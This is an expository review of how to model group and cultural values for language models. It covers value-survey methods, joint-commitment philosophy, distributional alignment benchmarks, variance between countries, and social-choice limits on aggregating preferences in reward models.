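Witte and colleagues therefore propose that a culture's values are the distribution of its members' profiles. They also object to comparing the people in a country with the items in a test. Psychologists check that test items correlate positively before adding them up, but nobody makes this check for the people in a country. On Schwartz's circle, the ideal profile of someone who puts conformity first correlates at −.94 with that of someone who puts hedonism first. Psychologists would not put two items with that correlation in the same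 test without reversing one of them.

This is a good objection if a culture shifts people's values in opposite directions, as it might in a country split between religious and secular schools, but it is weaker if the culture shifts everyone's values in somewhat the same direction. For example, if a society slightly raised everyone's regard for tradition, including that of both conformists and hedonists, the average would rise too.

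Their own method starts from ten ideal profiles, one for each of Schwartz's values. For example, someone who ranks stimulation first should rank its neighbours on the circle, hedonism and self-direction, next, then achievement and universalism, and so on, with tradition, conformity and security last. A program correlates each person's centred scores with all ten profiles and assigns the person to the profile with the highest correlation, if that correlation is at least .50. Everyone else goes into an eleventh, unclassified group. The researchers applied the method to about 92,000 answers from 30 countries in two rounds of the European Social Survey. The percentages below come from the 2012 round.

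| Best-fitting profile | Bulgaria | Finland | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 22.5 | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| Tradition | 13.3 | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Self-direction | 2.1 | 12.5 | 4.0 |
| Universalism | 2.6 | 28.4 | 5.6 |
| Benevolence | 11.7 | 26.4 | 8.2 |
| The other five values | 10.9 | 6.7 | 13.4 |
| Unclassified | 36.8 | 21.2 | 54.0 |

A developer can learn things from this table that averages would hide. Universalism is the most common type in Finland but covers fewer than a third of Finns, so a chatbot that treated it as "the Finnish value" would misdescribe most of them. Bulgaria has large groups at conformity and benevolence but very few people at universalism, even though universalism is next to benevolence on the circle.

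The large unclassified group is a serious weakness. It contains about 30% of all respondents and is the biggest group in Bulgaria and Israel. Some of these people may really have unusual priorities, but others may be unclassified only because the short questionnaire isn't very reliable. The researchers then reduce each country's percentages to a ranking of types, which discards much of the detail that made the distribution attractive. From the rankings they derive two dimensions to replace Schwartz's three, one running from preserving things to changing them and the other from dominance to "amenability". The percentages seem more useful for a model than the rankings or dimensions.

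### Groups that commit themselves

A distribution still describes only the group's members. Philosophers who think a group can hold a value of its own usually start by attacking the summative account of group belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* defines this as the view that a group believes something if and only if most of its members believe it and this is common knowledge among them. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert's counterexample is a company with two committees that have exactly the same members. One committee is drawing up a dress code and the other is assessing the telephones. If every member holds the same view on spandex, and they all know it, the summative account implies that the telephone committee holds that view too, even though it has never considered the matter.

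Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, gives a different account of what makes a view the group's own. Two or more people are jointly committed once each has openly expressed readiness for the commitment and all of them know this. They can commit to a goal, to a belief, or to valuing something "as a body", which means acting and speaking together as a single holder of that value would. No one can cancel the commitment alone, and each person gains the standing to demand that the others keep to it and to rebuke them if they don't. Gilbert stresses that this creates no new centre of consciousness, so the theory doesn't require a group mind.

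The members don't have to agree with the group's view privately, either. As Andersen (2017) explains, they need only have expressed their willingness to let it stand as the group's. For example, a committee of three might have to decide which students get a scholarship for study abroad. One member would put exam results first, another applicants from remote regions, and the third future scientists. They can't agree, so they settle on financial need, which each of them ranks second. The committee is now bound to put need first, although no member personally does. If the first member starts pushing for a wealthy student with perfect marks, the others can tell her that this isn't what the committee values, and she can't object that none of them personally puts need first.

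One might object that the committee is only acting as if it valued need. Townsend's *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* raises a similar objection to Gilbert's theory of belief. A commitment to do something as a body looks more like a plan than a belief, so Townsend proposes that the members should instead be jointly committed to the proposition as true. The objection may be more pressing for values, because Anderson's account ties valuing to attitudes such as love and respect, and a committee presumably feels neither. But a model that sorts the applications doesn't need to settle this, because the agreement is a good reason to rank need first even if "value" is only a convenient word for what the members have committed to.

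In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an agent needs representations of how the world is, motivations concerning how it should be, and the capacity to act on both. A well-organised group can meet these conditions. The scholarship committee has information about the applicants, a settled priority and the power to award money, and it can correct itself when a decision doesn't fit its earlier ones. List and Pettit also argue that a group can't always follow its members' majority view on each question and keep its judgements consistent, so its attitudes can differ from theirs. Someone can agree that a committee has values and still accept normative individualism, as List and Pettit do, which holds that only people ultimately matter.

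The philosophical case is strong for committees, companies and monasteries, but it gives almost no support to modelling people by age or ethnicity, because the members of such groups have made no joint commitment. A country falls in between, since its parliament can commit it to things but most citizens never took part in the decision. However, according to Andersen, Gilbert thinks joint commitments can discourage members from pursuing doubts about the group's view. A model could make this worse by holding a committee to its stated value long after every member has privately changed their mind.

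### Matching a population's answers

Work on language models mostly concerns populations rather than committees, and two collections of survey questions made this work easy to measure. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues published the first, OpinionQA, in 2023, using questions from a long-running Pew Research Center panel survey. Kim and colleagues tested their value profiles on it. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) describes a version with 1,506 questions on topics such as politics, religion and culture. For each question, a researcher can compare the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers with the shares of people who chose them. GlobalOpinionQA, by Esin Durmus and colleagues, extended the comparison to other countries. The processed version used in recent experiments has 2,088 questions and 28,763 country-question pairs, covering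 131 countries.

Both collections treat the summary of a group's answers as the target. They don't measure what the group's institutions uphold, and many of the questions ask for opinions on current issues, which may or may not rest on values. In one of Jo's examples, Americans say how high a priority the government should give to spending more on education. About 54% call it a top priority, 34% important but not a top priority, 8% a lower priority, and 4% say the government shouldn't do it.

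Jo tried to teach a model such distributions directly. Training on the most popular answer alone would push the model towards giving that answer every time. Instead, Jo used all the answers, weighted by their popularity:

loss = −(sum over answers of share of people × ln(model's probability))

If people split 60 to 40 between two answers, a model that predicts 60 to 40 has a cross-entropy loss of 0.67, and one that predicts 90 to 10 has a loss of 0.98, even though both rank the majority answer first. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares of people who chose each answer.

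The experiment used a small Llama model from 2024 with about a billion parameters. Jo measured its errors by how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale of answers, to match the survey. Mistaking "top priority" for "should not be done" therefore counts three times as much as mistaking it for "important". On questions the model hadn't seen, training reduced the average error from 0.22 to 0.13. A simpler method, which flattens or sharpens all the model's predictions by the same amount, reduced it only to 0.17. Choosing the best amount separately for each question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires knowing the survey result in advance.

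Training the model on one subject usually improved its predictions about other subjects. Training on questions about politics or COVID, for example, made it much better at predicting Americans' trust in institutions. We would expect this if opinions on different subjects have common sources, but it doesn't show that those sources are values.

The training also had side effects. The model trained on OpinionQA did worse on most of the general-knowledge topics that Jo plotted. Another version, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, got better at general knowledge but started telling jokes without punchlines and cut off about a third of its stories. A larger model might be less affected, but these results are a reason to test a model's other abilities after training it on a population's opinions.

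### Building a population from smaller groups

Survey data don't exist for every question in every country. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, try to estimate a country's answers without any, using only public statistics about who lives there. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model chooses which characteristics matter for the question. Age and gender always count, and the model can add education, religion or ethnicity.
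2. A program forms every combination of these characteristics and estimates its size by multiplying the shares. If half of a country's people are women, a fifth are under 30 and two fifths are Catholic, young Catholic women get a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04. A language model then removes combinations that it considers implausible.
3. For each remaining group, a model writes a typical persona and then several different perspectives that people like this might have on the question.
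4. A model predicts the answers from each perspective. The program averages the predictions within each group and then across groups.

The researchers compared this with three other methods on all 28,763 pairs in GlobalOpinionQA. The figures below are distances between predicted and real answers, so lower is better and 0 is a perfect match. Modular Pluralism, which did best among the other methods for three of the four models, averages the predictions of models trained on texts from different communities.

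| Method | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the country | 0.322 | 0.418 | 0.391 | 0.408 |
| Ask the model to consider several viewpoints | 0.391 | 0.481 | 0.389 | 0.423 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.329 | 0.337 | 0.355 | 0.337 |
| Demographic pluralism | 0.287 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.276 |

Most of these models did badly when given only the country's name, partly because they put too much probability on a single answer. In 57% of the pairs, no answer had the support of more than 60% of people, so there is often no single national opinion for a model to predict. Demographic pluralism gained most on these divided questions.

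The method in the last row gives every group the same weight, so a group with 1% of the population counts as much as one with 20%. Weighting the groups by their estimated size worked slightly worse for all four models. Wu and colleagues found that predictions tended to be less accurate for the larger groups, which helps explain the result, but they don't know why this happens. If the program had reconstructed each group's opinions correctly and estimated the group sizes well, weighting by size should have worked better. So the method predicts national totals better than the other methods do, but it doesn't accurately show how a nation's groups produce them.

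Training on real survey data can still work much better than demographic pluralism, but not reliably. On questions held out from training, a Mistral model trained on survey answers with other researchers' method reached a distance of 0.217, compared with 0.292 for demographic pluralism. Qwen2.5-7B, trained the same way, reached 0.539, twice the distance of demographic pluralism. All four models are small and some are several years old, so these gaps may be narrower or reversed in newer models.

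### When a group's norms change

A survey also goes out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), by three Google DeepMind researchers, uses a mathematical model to study what happens if everyone has a personal assistant that learns their values while the norms around them change. The model represents a user's values, the assistant's record of them and the values best suited to the user's surroundings as three points in a space. At each step, the user's values move a little towards those best suited to her surroundings, and the assistant pulls them back towards its record. The assistant also slowly updates its record towards her current values.

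In the simplest case, with one user and surroundings that drift at a steady speed, she ends up behind them by

lag = (a + l) / (l × w) × drift per step

where a is the strength of the assistant's pull, l is how quickly it updates its record, and w is how quickly the user learns from her surroundings. With the researchers' default settings of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, she lags by 40 steps' worth of drift. Without any pull from the assistant, she would lag by 20. If the assistant updated its record five times as fast, the lag would fall to 24.

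If Ana moves abroad and adopts her new neighbours' more relaxed attitude to family visits, an assistant with only her old profile might keep reminding her of duties she no longer feels. The researchers propose that an assistant should pull a user less strongly towards her old values when they have fallen far behind those of the people around her. To measure that gap, the assistant has to know something about those people's values, which it can't learn from her past answers. The remedy for this problem with personal assistants therefore requires a model of the group.

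They also warn that distinct communities could lose their own norms. If one group's surroundings favour a value of +1 and another's favour −1, strong enough ties between the groups pull everyone towards 0, which suits neither. In this version of the model, though, the assistants' values eventually match their users' and the assistants stop having any effect, so the collapse comes from social influence and would happen without AI. In an extension where a developer adds the same set of values to every assistant, the AI does create a pull towards uniformity.

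These results all come from equations and simulations, not from data about people. The model also counts a close fit with one's surroundings as success. Tomašev and colleagues note that resisting social change can be a moral necessity, and an assistant that adapted its users to every new norm would have helped people fit in under some terrible governments. The safer lesson is that a group model should include the date its data were collected, and that an assistant should tell Ana about the local norms without pushing her to adopt them.

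### Stereotypes and variation within groups

A distribution of opinions within a group doesn't assign every member the same opinion, as a stereotype would. This is the best reply to critics who say that group modelling turns people into stereotypes. For example, reporting an even split among young Catholic women doesn't attribute a particular view to any one of them. Leaving groups out doesn't make a model neutral either, because its answers still reflect some point of view. Wu and colleagues cite work suggesting that language models overrepresent the values of rich Western societies.

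But a predicted distribution can still reflect a stereotype. If a model has learned an exaggerated picture of a religious minority, it may predict a split of 90 to 10 where the true one is 55 to 45. Wu and colleagues accept that their personas may reproduce stereotypes, and that the filter for implausible combinations may remove real minorities. To find out whether a prediction is wrong, researchers have to compare it with what members of the group say. Wu and colleagues could do this for 79% of their groups. The rest were in 17 countries without public data on individual respondents, so nobody can check the predictions there. Wu and colleagues say that their estimates shouldn't replace surveys or consultation with the people concerned.

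Another objection is that people within a group differ too much for the group to be worth modelling. Schwartz can reply that his averages measure a society's pressures and were never meant to describe each member. Witte and colleagues see the variation as part of what a culture is. Wu and colleagues found that modelling the variation brought a model's answers much closer to the real ones. When they used one perspective per group instead of several, the distance from the real answers rose from 0.211 to 0.314 for countries, and from 0.267 to 0.381 for the demographic groups within them. Even with several perspectives, the errors were larger for the demographic groups than for whole countries, which suggests that some errors cancel out in the national total.

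These replies help when the question is about a population, as it is for the health ministry. They help little with advice to one person, since even a perfect distribution wouldn't show where Ana falls in it. Neither objection has much force in the scholarship committee's case. The member who privately cares most about exam results can't complain that a model stereotyped her by ranking need first, because it applied a priority she had agreed to and made no guess about her values.

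## How much a group tells about its members

Knowing Ana's country can't tell us for certain what she values, but it might help us guess. How much it helps is the main factual question between people who would model values by individual and those who would model them by group. Psychologists have a standard way to measure this and several very large surveys to apply it to.

### The share of variation between groups

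The measure is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of all variation in a score that lies between groups and not among the members of a group:

intraclass correlation = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose two people in one country rate tradition 2 and 4, and two people in another rate it 3 and 5. The country averages are 3 and 4, each 0.5 from the overall mean of 3.5, so the variance between countries is 0.25. Each person is 1 point from their own country's average, so the variance within countries is 1. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between countries, which here is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. It would be 1 if people within each country gave the same rating but the countries differed, and 0 if all countries had the same average.

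With a figure of 0.10, knowing Ana's country would improve a program's guesses about her values only slightly. It would remove 10% of the variance in the program's errors, but the typical size of an error is the square root of the variance, so it would shrink by only about 5%. Even in an unusually traditional country, with an average two standard deviations above that of the typical country, about a quarter of people would value tradition less than the world average if scores follow bell curves.

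### What the surveys found

In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) examined how much value priorities vary across countries and how far people within a country share them. They used three datasets, each with a different measure of values.

| Questionnaire | Respondents | Countries | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | Students and teachers | 67 | 41,968 |
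| Portrait Values Questionnaire | Representative samples | 19, all European | 42,359 |
| World Values Survey | Representative samples | 62 | 84,887 |

The variety of samples matters because students and teachers may differ less between countries than other people do, which would make countries look more alike than they are. The two representative datasets reduce this risk.

Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement about values across countries, and concluded that strong claims that culture determines values are false. People nearly everywhere considered values connected with autonomy, close relationships and competence very important. So if Ana cares about independence and about her parents, we can infer very little from this about where she grew up.

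A value that expresses a shared culture should presumably differ between countries while people within each country agree on it. Fischer and Schwartz judged that only conformity values showed a suitable pattern. They also ruled out two possible sources of error in the questionnaire results. People might rate themselves against their neighbours, so that a fairly obedient person in a very obedient country gives a low rating and the difference between countries disappears. People in different countries might also use rating scales differently.

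There is no agreed threshold above which culture "determines" a value. Ng, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture*, therefore used personality as a benchmark, assuming that culture doesn't determine it. Among 144,857 workers from 31 major language groups, language group explained 7–17% of the variance in values, depending on the value, and 3–12% of the variance in personality. They found no significant difference between the two. The personality figures look about right, since a 2024 study by Stackhouse and colleagues, summarised by Stehlík (2025) in *We are probably more similar*, found that nations explained 3.1–11% of the variance in personality traits.

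I find the benchmark less convincing than the percentages.

If culture also shapes personality, similar shares don't show how strongly it shapes personality or values. A language group is a rough stand-in for a culture, because it may combine Spanish speakers in Madrid and Lima. But 7–17% is a useful estimate regardless of the comparison with personality. It means that at least 83% of the variation in each value was among people who share a language.

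Country matters more for some subjects than for others. In *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025) analysed 243 questions from the World Values Survey, with data from 147,260 people in 88 countries. They based most of their figures on a less Western-dominated subset of 59 countries.

| Subject of the questions | Share of variance between countries |
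|---|---|
| Science and technology | 9% |
| Economy | 13% |
| Corruption | 17% |
| Migration | 17% |
| Religion | 26% |
| Sexuality | 31% |

Even for religion and sexuality, most of the variation lies within countries. Countries differed a lot in how important people considered religion, but hardly at all in how important they considered family. Palikot and colleagues report a similar result from Fischer and Schwartz's data, where country accounted for about 25% of the variance in how people rated being "devout". A developer can therefore give nationality some weight when first guessing a user's religious views, but should give it very little when guessing whether she values her family.

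A low share for countries is a reason not to use nationality to predict a person's values, but culture may still have a strong influence. A country split between religious and secular schools, for example, contains at least two cultures, and the difference between them is counted in the intraclass correlation as variation among individuals.

### Asking compared with guessing

Measurement error makes all these shares too low. If Ana misreads a question, her mistake adds to the spread of answers within her country but barely moves the national average. The two-item scores in the European Social Survey have an average reliability of about .57, so about 57% of the variance in a score reflects real differences between people. If countries account for 10% of the total variance in such a score, they account for about 18% of the real variance (0.10 / 0.57).

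That is a fairer figure for nationality, but by the same calculation, Ana's answers to the two questions about tradition would account for 57% of the real differences, over three times as much as her country. A program that used her country as well as her answers would do only slightly better, accounting for about 61%. This assumes that errors are independent of people's countries and of their real values.

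Answers on other subjects are less useful, since GPT-4o needed 50 of them to do as well as it did with a short demographic description. A developer should therefore ask the user one or two questions about the values at stake, and rely on her country mainly when she has said nothing relevant.

### Why national averages can still be precise

None of this undermines Schwartz's case for national averages. With an intraclass correlation of 0.10, differences between people in the same country make up 0.90 of the variance in individual scores. These differences largely cancel out in the average of 100 randomly chosen people, where they contribute only 0.90 / 100 = 0.009. Differences between countries still contribute 0.10, so the average has a reliability of 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.009) ≈ 0.92. If researchers surveyed another 100 people in every country, the old and new averages would correlate at about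 0.92.

Averaging cancels the other influences on people's answers only if those influences are independent from one person to the next. Suppose the interviews in one country follow a terrorist attack, and everybody there rates security higher than usual. Interviewing more people that week won't help, because they have all heard the same news. A poor translation of one question has a similar effect. If shared influences like these make up 0.02 of the 0.10 variance between countries, even the average of a million people's answers has a reliability of at most 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.80 as a measure of anything lasting.

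With that caution, a developer can survey a few hundred well-chosen people per country to compare national averages or test whether a model ranks countries correctly. The same survey would be a poor basis for telling users from those countries what they care about.

### When relations between values reverse

Another mistake is to assume that values that correlate across national averages also correlate across individuals. For example, two countries might have three people each, with scores for how much each person values authority and humility.

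| | Authority | Humility |
|---|---|---|
| Country X, first person | 1 | 3 |
| Country X, second person | 2 | 2 |
| Country X, third person | 3 | 1 |
| Country Y, first person | 4 | 6 |
| Country Y, second person | 5 | 5 |
| Country Y, third person | 6 | 4 |

Within each country, people who care more about authority care less about humility, and the correlation is −1. But the average for both values is 2 in X and 5 in Y, so people in Y care more about both on average, and the correlation between the country averages is +1. Any two points that differ on both values give a perfect correlation, but adding a third country with an average of 8 for both would leave it at +1.

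The ecological fallacy is inferring the relation among persons from the relation among groups. The opposite inference, from persons to groups, can also fail. When all six people are pooled, the correlation is about +.54, so a program trained on the pooled data would predict that someone who values authority also values humility, which would be wrong about the people in both countries.

Such a reversal could have a real cause. In a society with strict ranks, schools might teach all children to respect authority and be humble, but the most ambitious pupils might value humility less than the others do. The reversal could also come from how people use the rating scale. Everyone in Y gives higher ratings than everyone in X, and if a researcher subtracts each person's mean from their ratings, as with Ana and Ben, the two countries become identical.

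Fischer and Poortinga (2012), in *Are cultural values the same as the values of individuals?*, examined whether personal, social and cultural values have a similar structure, meaning which values go together and which conflict. Earlier, Hofstede had found four dimensions among countries but no matching ones among individuals, and Schwartz had analysed the individual and cultural levels separately and found a different set of values at each.

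Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues (2010), in *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?*, compared the two levels directly, using the Schwartz Value Survey in samples of 53 and 66 countries. They drew one map of the values from individuals' ratings and another from countries' averages, placing values close together if their ratings rose and fell together. They then shifted, rotated and rescaled the maps to match as closely as possible, and measured the remaining difference. The maps were substantially similar but fell somewhat short of a full match.

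Fischer and colleagues traced part of the mismatch to the small number of countries. With only 53 of them, two unrelated values could easily show a correlation of .25 by chance, whereas in a sample of thousands of people the correlation would be close to zero. Another part came from items that were in different places on the two maps.

So complete reversals like the one between X and Y don't seem typical of Schwartz's values. A developer can use his circle as a first guess about which national averages will rise together, but should check any pair of values against country-level data. Inferences from countries to individuals need checking too. Countries with high embeddedness have larger households on average, but that is no reason to assume that a user who values tradition lives in a large household.

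### Agreement with a language model

A person's country might also indicate how closely a model's answers match her own. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tested this with ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. They compared the models' answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel who took part in the 2023–24 round of the European Social Survey. They selected 47 questions, including 21 of Schwartz's portraits and others on topics such as trust, climate change and gay rights. They asked each model each question 20 times in English, used its most common answer, and left out questions that some models wouldn't answer.

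For each question, they calculated

agreement = 1 − (distance between the person's answer and the model's / number of possible answers)

If Ana answers 2 on a five-point scale and the model answers 4, their agreement is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Her overall score is her average agreement across the questions. The researchers then tried to predict people's scores from their country, from 15 social characteristics such as education, income and religion, and from both together.

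Country alone explained 7.3% of the variation for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 15–22% for the other eight models. This was at least about as much as all 15 social characteristics explained together. Country and social characteristics combined explained between 27.8% (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8% (Claude Opus 4.7), so each contains information that the other lacks.

The social characteristics that Wightman and colleagues measured, such as education and churchgoing, explain little of the difference between countries. When the researchers reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same social make-up, the differences hardly changed. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the national averages fell only from 0.0315 to 0.0294.

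The result depended heavily on the questions. When the researchers used only Schwartz's 21 portraits, country explained much less than it had with the broader questions, and much less than the social characteristics did, for the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model for which country still explained far more than the social characteristics. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the broader questions may partly capture a country's political climate and media. Two people can share an abstract value such as fairness and still disagree about adoption by gay couples, perhaps because they grew up with different public debates.

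These percentages describe variation in people's agreement with a model, not how much of the variation in their values lies between countries. Suppose a model answers 3 on a five-point scale, everyone in one country answers 1, and everyone in another answers 5. Both countries then have an agreement score of 0.6, so country explains none of the variation in agreement even though it explains all of the variation in the answers. This could affect the actual results, because Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tended to choose the middle of the scale. Comparing the 27.8% with the 7–17% for language groups therefore doesn't show that country matters more than psychologists thought.

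The study gives developers good reason to check a model's agreement with people by both country and social group. Average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.09 higher for Sweden than for Bulgaria. The largest gap for any social characteristic was 0.05, between Protestants, who scored highest among religious denominations, and Muslims, who scored lowest. A check by country alone would miss this religious gap. More complex statistical models that allowed the characteristics to interact predicted agreement only slightly better, so checking every combination of country, income and religion may be unnecessary. These findings apply to Europe, to questions in English and to multiple-choice answers, which may differ from what the models write in ordinary conversations.

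### Telling a model where someone lives

Even when a country's answers are distinctive, a model may not reflect them accurately. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tests GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 101 questions based on the World Values Survey, in 13 combinations of language and country. The prompts either mentioned no country, described the user as being from a particular country, asked the model to play someone from there, or asked how people there would answer. Mentioning a country often changed the answers substantially, but didn't always bring them closer to those of the country's people.

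Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) argue that social and personality traits are only indirect proxies for the values behind people's answers. To simulate a population, they instead draw value profiles from a survey of it, turn each profile into a written persona, and combine the model's answers for all the personas. This method uses group data without assuming that any member is typical, but it still requires a survey of the population. Without one, a developer can't tell whether adding "the user is from Bulgaria" to a prompt has brought the model's answers closer to those of Bulgarians or moved them further away.

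## Combining many people's values in one model

Abels and colleagues combine the answers of many personas to predict a survey's results. The developer of a chatbot that advises people like Ana also needs a rule for combining views when those people disagree, because the chatbot often has to settle on one answer. Aggregation is any rule that turns many people's values or preferences into one result. Economists and political scientists have long studied such rules in a field called social choice theory, and several of its best-known results show how the obvious rules fail.

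### When majorities contradict themselves

The most obvious rule is to follow the majority. Suppose a developer asks three users what a chatbot should advise by default when someone has a place at a university abroad.

| User | Best answer | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Go | Wait a year | Stay |
| Ben | Stay | Go | Wait a year |
| Carla | Wait a year | Stay | Go |

Ana and Ben prefer going to waiting, Ana and Carla prefer waiting to staying, and Ben and Carla prefer staying to going. Whichever answer the developer picks, two of the three users would prefer the same alternative. Each user's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a loop. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the French philosopher and mathematician who described it in 1785.

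The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. His theorem covers any rule that takes the rankings of two or more people over at least three options and produces a ranking for the group. In its usual modern form, it says that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings people submit.
- The group's ranking covers every pair of options, allowing ties, and contains no cycles.
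- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences prevail whatever the others want.

A developer can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. For example, majority voting doesn't produce cycles if the answers lie on a line from bold to cautious and each person likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal. Ben's ranking doesn't fit this pattern because he puts the middle answer last. If most real disagreements do fit it, majority voting may work well enough.

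Developers can also avoid Arrow's result by collecting more than rankings, because the theorem assumes that the rule has no information about how strongly people feel. If users rate each answer from 0 to 10, the developer can add up the ratings, and the totals never form a cycle. But adding them assumes that a 9 from Ana means as much as a 9 from Ben, which is doubtful if Ana gives nearly everything a high rating.

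Judgements can conflict in a similar way, in what philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Suppose the three users agree that a chatbot should recommend an option if and only if it understands the person's values and its recommendation would leave her free to decide.

| User | Does it understand her values? | Would she stay free to decide? | Should it recommend an option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
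| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A developer will build a chatbot that makes recommendations if they poll users on the two reasons, but not if they poll them on whether it should make recommendations. List and Pettit use cases like this to argue that a group's judgements can differ from its members'. Such cases matter for language models because some training methods collect verdicts on particular answers, while others collect general principles.

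So individual values don't determine a group's values until someone chooses a rule, and reasonable rules can give different results.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Developers who train a reward model on pooled comparisons adopt a rule for combining people's preferences, whether or not they mean to. The reward model doesn't learn who made each choice or why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They prove that, given unlimited data and equally frequent comparisons of every pair, standard training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that in effect scores each answer by the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other answers.

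The Borda winner can differ from the majority's first choice. Suppose three of five annotators rank "go" first, "stay" second and "wait" third, while the other two rank "stay" first, "wait" second and "go" third. If a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none, "stay" wins with seven points to six for "go", even though a majority ranked "go" first.

| Answer | Share who prefer it to "go" | Share who prefer it to "stay" | Share who prefer it to "wait" | Borda count |
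|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Stay | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Wait | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

"Go" beats both other answers by a majority, but "stay" has the highest count because nobody ranks it last. A reward model fitted to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula would score "stay" about 0.3 higher than "go", which implies that 58% of people prefer "stay" to "go", when only 40% do.

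If the developer had never included "wait", "go" would have won by 60% to 40%, though one could defend "stay" as a sensible compromise. The Borda count violates Arrow's condition that a group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. A developer can therefore change which answer a model favours by adding an answer that no annotator ranks first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also gain by lying. If two of the three who favour "go" claimed to like "stay" least, the count for "stay" would drop to 50% and "go" would win.

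The Borda winner also may not be the answer that benefits people most on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users have well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Leaving the information out is slightly more convenient for most users but could mean a poorer student loses her place. Comparisons show that the majority prefers the shorter answer, but not how weak that preference is. The paper proves that no method can always rank answers correctly by average benefit using comparisons alone. Ordinary training does get this ranking right if the hidden differences behave like random noise that affects every answer in the same way.

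A developer can at least look for hidden disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores, using a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. When the researchers pooled the two kinds of comparison, the answers explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. They then tried a more cautious method, which judged each answer by the low end of its range. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The best cautious model did so for 13%, but was two percentage points less accurate about helpfulness. The method is useful for detecting disagreement, although the test involved annotators with different instructions rather than different values.

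### How much a combined model can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the loss of average benefit can get. They define the distortion of a training method as

distortion = best achievable average benefit / average benefit from the trained model

in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the benefit that a better model could have given them. Benefits run from 0 to 1, and each person chooses between answers by a Bradley–Terry formula of her own. A number β describes how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more.

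A numerical version of their central example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose β is 5 and a fifth of users get a benefit of 1 from an answer about scholarships and nothing from an ordinary answer. The other four fifths get 0.1 from the ordinary answer and nothing from the scholarship answer. The minority choose the scholarship answer more than 99% of the time, and the majority choose the ordinary answer about 62% of the time. Each answer then wins about half of all comparisons, even though the average benefit is 0.2 for the scholarship answer and 0.08 for the ordinary answer. If a single scholarship answer is hidden among many ordinary ones, no method that gets only one comparison from each person can find it.

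From this kind of case, Gölz and colleagues derive a limit. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 1.1 when β is 1 and 2.5 when β is 5. Standard training with a reward model has a higher worst case, of up to 6.4 when β is 5. The position is worse still in practice, because developers usually keep the trained model close to the original one to preserve its other abilities. Under that constraint, the worst case for standard training grows exponentially with β.

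An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the limit, with or without the constraint. It searches for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. Without the constraint, it would always choose "go" in the example with five annotators. In the Condorcet cycle, it would give each of the three answers a third of the time, which treats the users equally but leaves Ana's advice to chance.

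These are worst cases constructed for proofs, so they don't show how much benefit today's chatbots lose. The framework's goal is to maximize average benefit, which assumes that benefits to different people are comparable. A model with the best possible average could still leave a small minority with no benefit.

### An experiment with real disagreement

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when developers change whose feedback they use and how they combine it. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. Raters of the same answer disagreed roughly 85% of the time.

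Some of the disagreement was related to gender, politics and race. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a statistical model of ordered categories and probably describe odds rather than distances on the five-point scale.

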